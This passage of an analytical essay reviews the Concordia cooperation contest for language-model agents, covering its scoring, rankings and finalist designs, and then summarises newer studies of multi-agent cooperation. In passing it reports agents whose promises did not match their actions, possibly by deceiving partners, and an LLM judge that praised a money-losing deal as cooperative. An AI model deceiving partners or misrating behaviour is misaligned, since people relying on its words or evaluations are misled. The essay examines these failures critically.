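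Haggling has a similar problem. A merchant who sells apples for 4.90 gets a much higher return than one who sells them for 3, although both deals create the same 4 coins of value. In visitor mode, a personal return therefore rewards hard bargaining as well as reaching a deal. Resident mode should be less affected when two copies of an agent trade with each other, provided the score averages over the copies. One copy's gain from a better price is then cancelled by the other's loss.

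The reward model worked from events that the Game Master had generated, and it may have added its own mistakes. An error by either could change an agent's score. Ordinary code probably did much of the arithmetic, since Ecosyste.ms lists several components for calculating payoffs. Some entrants felt that the evaluation measures did not always match their intuitive idea of cooperation.

Some of the held-out scenarios also had partners who offered no real opportunity to cooperate. The organisers included them to test whether agents could adapt, having asked entrants for agents that find and carry out cooperative strategies "while minimizing irrational losses". This was worth testing. If nobody else is going to strike, Rosa loses £3 by striking alone and helps no one, and an agent that can't recognise this would be easy to exploit.

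But in those scenarios an agent earns a high return mostly by protecting itself. When the organisers combine these scenarios with the others in one ranking, an agent can make up for weak cooperation by being hard to cheat. Separate rankings for cooperative and uncooperative partners would show whether an agent was good at cooperating or at protecting itself. The organisers could also have reported what the background players earned, as Leibo and his colleagues had suggested for Melting Pot.

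## What the contest found and how far it reaches

Participants made 878 submission attempts, and the organisers tested the 25 final agents. Smith and colleagues report that the agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0, the lowest score possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The standard error was only 0.005, so repeating the same tests would probably give nearly the same average. Different scenarios might give a different average, because results varied a lot between the 14 in the final test. The average was above 0.5 in several of them and close to 0.9 in one.

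Smith and colleagues write that the average leaves "considerable room for future progress". This is probably true, but it's hard to know how much room, since even a worker who joined a unanimous strike in the earlier example scored only 0.57. The report also gives no human scores, so 0.426 could be poor or fairly good by human standards.

### Fifteen above the baseline, five clearly better

In March 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced that 15 submissions had performed better than its best baseline agent. The contest report's Elo ratings also place 15 submissions above the rational agent. The highest-rated submission, MegaMind, has a rating of 1588, and the rational agent has 1477. By the standard Elo formula, this 111-point difference means MegaMind should do better than the baseline in about 65% of comparisons (1 / (1 + 10^(−111/400)) ≈ 0.65).

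Most of the other differences are smaller. The first and last agents are only 176 points apart, which gives the first a 73% chance of beating the last. The fifteenth is 3 points above the rational agent, so the two are almost equally likely to win.

Smith and colleagues also compared each agent's scores with the rational agent's, using a statistical model that accounts for some scenarios being harder than others. Only five agents were significantly better than the rational agent. Most were about as good or significantly worse, so most teams did not clearly improve on an agent that was already in the library.

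The baseline may have improved late in the contest. Version 1.8.9, released six days after final submissions were due, included improvements to "a few baseline agents", according to Ecosyste.ms. The release notes don't include their names, so it's unclear whether the rational agent was one of them.

### How the ranking rule changes the order

The five submissions with the highest Elo ratings went on to the final, along with the rational agent. Taehun Cha, a PhD candidate at Korea University, won with an agent that had come fourth in the first round. MegaMind, which had come first in that round, finished last in the final.

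Smith and colleagues recalculated the results with several rules from voting theory. Copeland's method counts how many rivals an agent beats head to head. Ranked Pairs accepts the most decisive head-to-head results first, and ignores any later result that contradicts them. An experimental method compares individual runs without averaging them first. These are the finalists' places under each rule, with an equals sign for a tie:

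| Agent | First round: Elo | Copeland | Ranked Pairs | Individual runs | Final: Elo | Final: voting rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MegaMind** | 1 | 1 | 1= | 2= | 6 | 4 |
| **fluffyagent** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **super_agent** | 3 | 6 | 1= | 4= | 4 | 5 |
| **Cha's agent** | 4 | 2= | 8 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| **Yun's loss-aversion agent** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4= | 3 | 3 |
| **Rational agent** | 16 | 14= | 14 | 16= | 5 | 6 |

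The text of the report doesn't always match its tables. According to the text, Cha's agent was never among the top five in the first round, but in the tables it is fourth by Elo and tied for second by Copeland's method. The text also says that the same three agents were the top three under every ranking method, which is true only of the final.

Cha's agent deserved to win the final, since it came first under every rule and beat each of the other five head to head. Its place in the full field is much less certain, because it would not have qualified if the organisers had used Ranked Pairs to choose five finalists.

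The first round also used the organisers' fixed background characters, while the final used other teams' agents. MegaMind chooses a personality to counter whoever it meets, which may work better against fixed characters than against agents that respond. This could explain the reversal, but nobody has tested it. Chance may also account for some of the reversal, because MegaMind's first-round lead over Cha's agent was only 24 points, which means it would be expected to win just 53% of comparisons.

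### What the finalists did

Cha's agent considers both the reward it expects from an action and the common ground between the agents before it acts, according to *Taehun Cha Wins the First Place from Concordia Contest @ Neurips 2024*, an announcement from his research group, AIML-K. In Haggling, for example, it might look for a price that both merchants seem willing to accept and check that the price is still profitable.

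Avinaash Anand Kulandaivel's fluffyagent came second. It first uses its observations to build a model of the world and the other players, then prompts the language model to reason about this as a "trusted advisor" with a knowledge of game theory, and finally combines everything into a decision. Hyeonggeun Yun's agent, which came third, gives each possible action a loss score from 0 to 10 and picks the one with the smallest expected loss. MegaMind uses the history of the interaction to choose from a collection of "expert" personalities.

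All four agents explicitly weigh their options, whereas a basic Concordia actor only asks what a person like itself would do. But many of the weaker agents also weighed their options. A second entry with "loss aversion" in its name came 18th by Elo, one point below the rational agent, so loss aversion alone can't explain Yun's success. Two teams built agents to recognise copies of themselves, which could have helped in resident mode, but those agents came 20th and 23rd.

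Complexity didn't guarantee success either. The code repository *Concordia Contest Neurips 2024* (2025) seems to contain the agent that finished 14th. It summarises the last 24 hours, retrieves the ten most relevant memories, follows detailed negotiation advice, checks whether other characters are behaving as expected, and tracks whom it can trust. Its rating was only 20 points above the rational agent's. Some of these parts may have helped and others hurt, but the report compares only whole agents.

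Twenty teams answered a survey after the contest. Teams that rated themselves higher at programming tended to finish higher, with a correlation of −0.81 between skill and final rank, where 1 is the best rank. Teams that rated themselves higher at working with language models tended to finish lower, with a correlation of +0.48. These figures are rough because there were so few teams and they rated their own skills. Still, the first correlation fits the different results of the two loss-aversion agents, where careful engineering may have mattered more than the idea.

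Teams that tried other core ideas before settling on one had an average rank of 10.4, compared with 22.0 for those that didn't. Fourteen teams felt that a lack of computing power limited how much they could test.

### Skills or settings?

Smith and colleagues used their scenario tags to estimate which skills the agents lacked. The average agent's expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower with each of five tags: persuasion, convention following, negotiation, discouraging antisocial behaviour and coordination.

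The organisers assigned the tags by setting, and there were eight tags for five settings. Reality Show was the only setting with the convention-following tag, so if agents did badly there, the cause could be difficulty with conventions or anything else about that setting. The coordination, hidden information and social networks tags all appeared only in Pub Coordination. The persuasion tag applied to every setting except Haggling, so the estimate of how much persuasion hurt agents' performance depends heavily on how Haggling differs from the other four.

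Five settings give only five averages, which are too few to estimate eight effects without further assumptions. The statistical model allows for correlations between tags, but this can't replace the missing comparisons. Some individual scenarios may have had their own tags, which would help a little. A better test would change only one skill within a single setting, for example by running the strike once with colleagues who are already willing to join and once with colleagues who need convincing.

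Smith and colleagues take the negative effects as a sign that the test measures cooperation, since agents did worse in settings that required more cooperative skills. But agents would also do worse in settings where the instructions were more confusing or the highest possible score was harder to reach.

A second analysis estimated each agent's abilities from its pattern of scores. Persuasion was the main ability separating the best agents from the rational agent, while the worst agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour. The analysis kept only the tags associated with lower scores, and reported ability profiles only for agents whose results it could predict reasonably well. Because the persuasion tag covered four of the five settings, an agent with a high persuasion estimate might simply have been good at most of the contest.

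### Bad partners or confused ones

An agent can get a low score because it is selfish or because the language model fails to keep to the task. Smith and colleagues list selfish decisions, distraction from the task and an inability to stick to goals among the common failures, and they often attribute these to the underlying model. Participants also complained that their agents' words often didn't match their actions. A worker who promises to strike and then turns up for work gets the same score whether she is deceiving her colleagues or the model has failed to carry her promise forward.

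One of the report's examples shows how hard it can be to tell good cooperation from bad bargaining. A merchant named Maeve tells a customer that she paid two coins for each of her apples, and offers them for one and a half. When the customer offers one coin, she suggests one and a quarter. If she paid two, she would lose three quarters of a coin on every apple at that price. Maeve could be bluffing about the cost, or the model could have made it up. But the report's summary of her behaviour, written by a language model, praises her adaptability, patience and "cooperative intent" and does not mention the apparent loss.

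This matters because Smith and colleagues also used a language model to rate agents on traits such as fairness and empathy. They report that these ratings correlated with higher scores, which gives the ratings some support. But a model that mistakes a bad deal for cooperation could rate an agent as more cooperative than it is.

Smith and colleagues replaced any score of minus infinity with the lowest possible score for the scenario, which may add to the confusion. If the minus-infinity scores came from runs that had broken down, the average includes technical failures as if they were the worst possible social behaviour.

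Such failures were more likely because the contest used Gemma 2 9B, a small model even in 2024. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes produced nothing meaningful and that they tested only one model. The contest therefore can't show how well language models in general could cooperate, even in late 2024. The scenarios also used only text, without tone of voice, facial expressions or other cues that people use to judge each other.

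Several participants found that their agents scored much higher during development than in the final evaluation. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been overfitted, meaning adapted too closely to the practice scenarios. This is plausible, since teams could submit an agent every day and adjust it in response to the leaderboard. But the final evaluation also included uncooperative background players, while those in development were all meant to be open to cooperation. This difference could have lowered scores even without overfitting.

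The payoff bug from the development phase should not have affected the final scores directly, because the evaluation used a later version, but it could have led teams to choose worse designs.

Leibo discussed cooperation, game theory and evaluation methods on a panel at the contest's NeurIPS session. *Panel Discussion with Diyi Yang, Fei Fang, José Hernández-Orallo and Joel Leibo* (NeurIPS, 2024) is a video without a transcript, so the joint report is the main written account of what he and his colleagues concluded.

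### Evidence from newer models

Smith and colleagues released the scenarios and the submitted agents, so researchers could run the contest again on a current model. Nobody seems to have published a rerun. A rerun would show how much of the low average was due to Gemma, and whether Cha's design still helps a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The model probably matters a great deal. *Agent Island* tests models in games where they cooperate, compete and persuade each other. Across 999 games between 49 models, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 had an estimated skill of 5.64, far ahead of second-placed gpt-5.2 at 3.10. But only one player can win each game, so a model can score well by using cooperation to beat others, and a high score doesn't necessarily make it a good partner.

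The same models can also look much more or less cooperative depending on whether cheating has consequences later in the game. *CoopEval* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their average payoff was 1.10 when nothing in the rules encouraged cooperation, 1.77 when they played repeatedly, and 1.41 and 1.36 under two versions of a reputation system.

Leibo co-authored *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), which varied how groups of agents governed themselves. Each group had eight agents that lived off a shared resource, such as the fish in a lake. In each of up to six cycles, the agents privately chose how much to take and then discussed the results. The remaining stock grew by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to a maximum. If the stock fell too low, the simulation ended.

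Some groups had no leader and some had a fixed one. In others, four candidates proposed policies and the remaining agents elected one candidate each cycle. The candidates' personalities ranged from altruistic to competitive. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are stronger than Gemma 2 9B but well behind the best models of late 2026.

Across all the experiments, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4% more in total than groups without leaders, and survived 128.6% longer. With GPT-4o and instructions to be truthful, leaderless groups lasted 1.9 cycles on average and none survived all six. Groups with elections lasted 4.5 cycles on average, and 63% survived all six. In a larger version with 20 GPT-4.1 agents, every leaderless group used up its resource in the first cycle.

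Elections weren't always the best arrangement. In the same GPT-4o experiments, groups with a fixed leader who cared about the group lasted 5.8 cycles and harvested 221 units, compared with 179 units for groups with elections. They also shared the harvest more evenly, scoring 0.97 against 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect equality. But groups with a fixed competitive leader lasted only 1.1 cycles, so Faulkner and colleagues see elections partly as protection against being stuck with a bad leader.

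The groups with elections differed from the leaderless groups in their members' personalities as well as in how they were governed. In a group of eight with elections, half the members were candidates with assigned personalities, and the altruistic ones sometimes took almost nothing for themselves. The leaderless groups had only neutral members. Some of the improvement may come from adding a few agents who leave more fish in the lake. Giving the leaderless groups the same mix of personalities would separate the effect of personality from the effect of elections.

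The strongest evidence about recent models comes from *Worse Together* by Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), who tested up to five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, in 77 scenarios where several users' requests competed for a shared resource. In each run, either one agent served all the users or each user had their own agent. They chose tasks that the models could handle individually, so their study comes closer than the contest to separating coordination problems from difficulty with the task itself.

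In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Opus 5, a single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result, while teams whose members could message each other achieved 30%. With Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 32% and 12%. Larger teams often failed because most agents did nothing. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%.

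Some of the failures had little to do with selfishness. In a setting where personal assistants placed group orders or made bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that completed the order, but that agent often acted before receiving it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 cases with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The agents then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the rule.

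At a simulated clinic, agents had to fit urgent appointments into a full calendar by moving routine patients. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 70.5% of cases, and a single agent in 84.3%. When the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers, and book before ending the call, the teams reached 95.3%. The models were evidently capable of much better teamwork than they showed without those instructions.

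Each team consisted of copies of one model, so these results don't show how well the agents would work with strangers. The remedies may also be harder to apply among strangers. The researchers could give every agent in the clinic the same instructions, but Paliskara and colleagues warn that agents in real shared workspaces may have no common guidance and nobody in charge.
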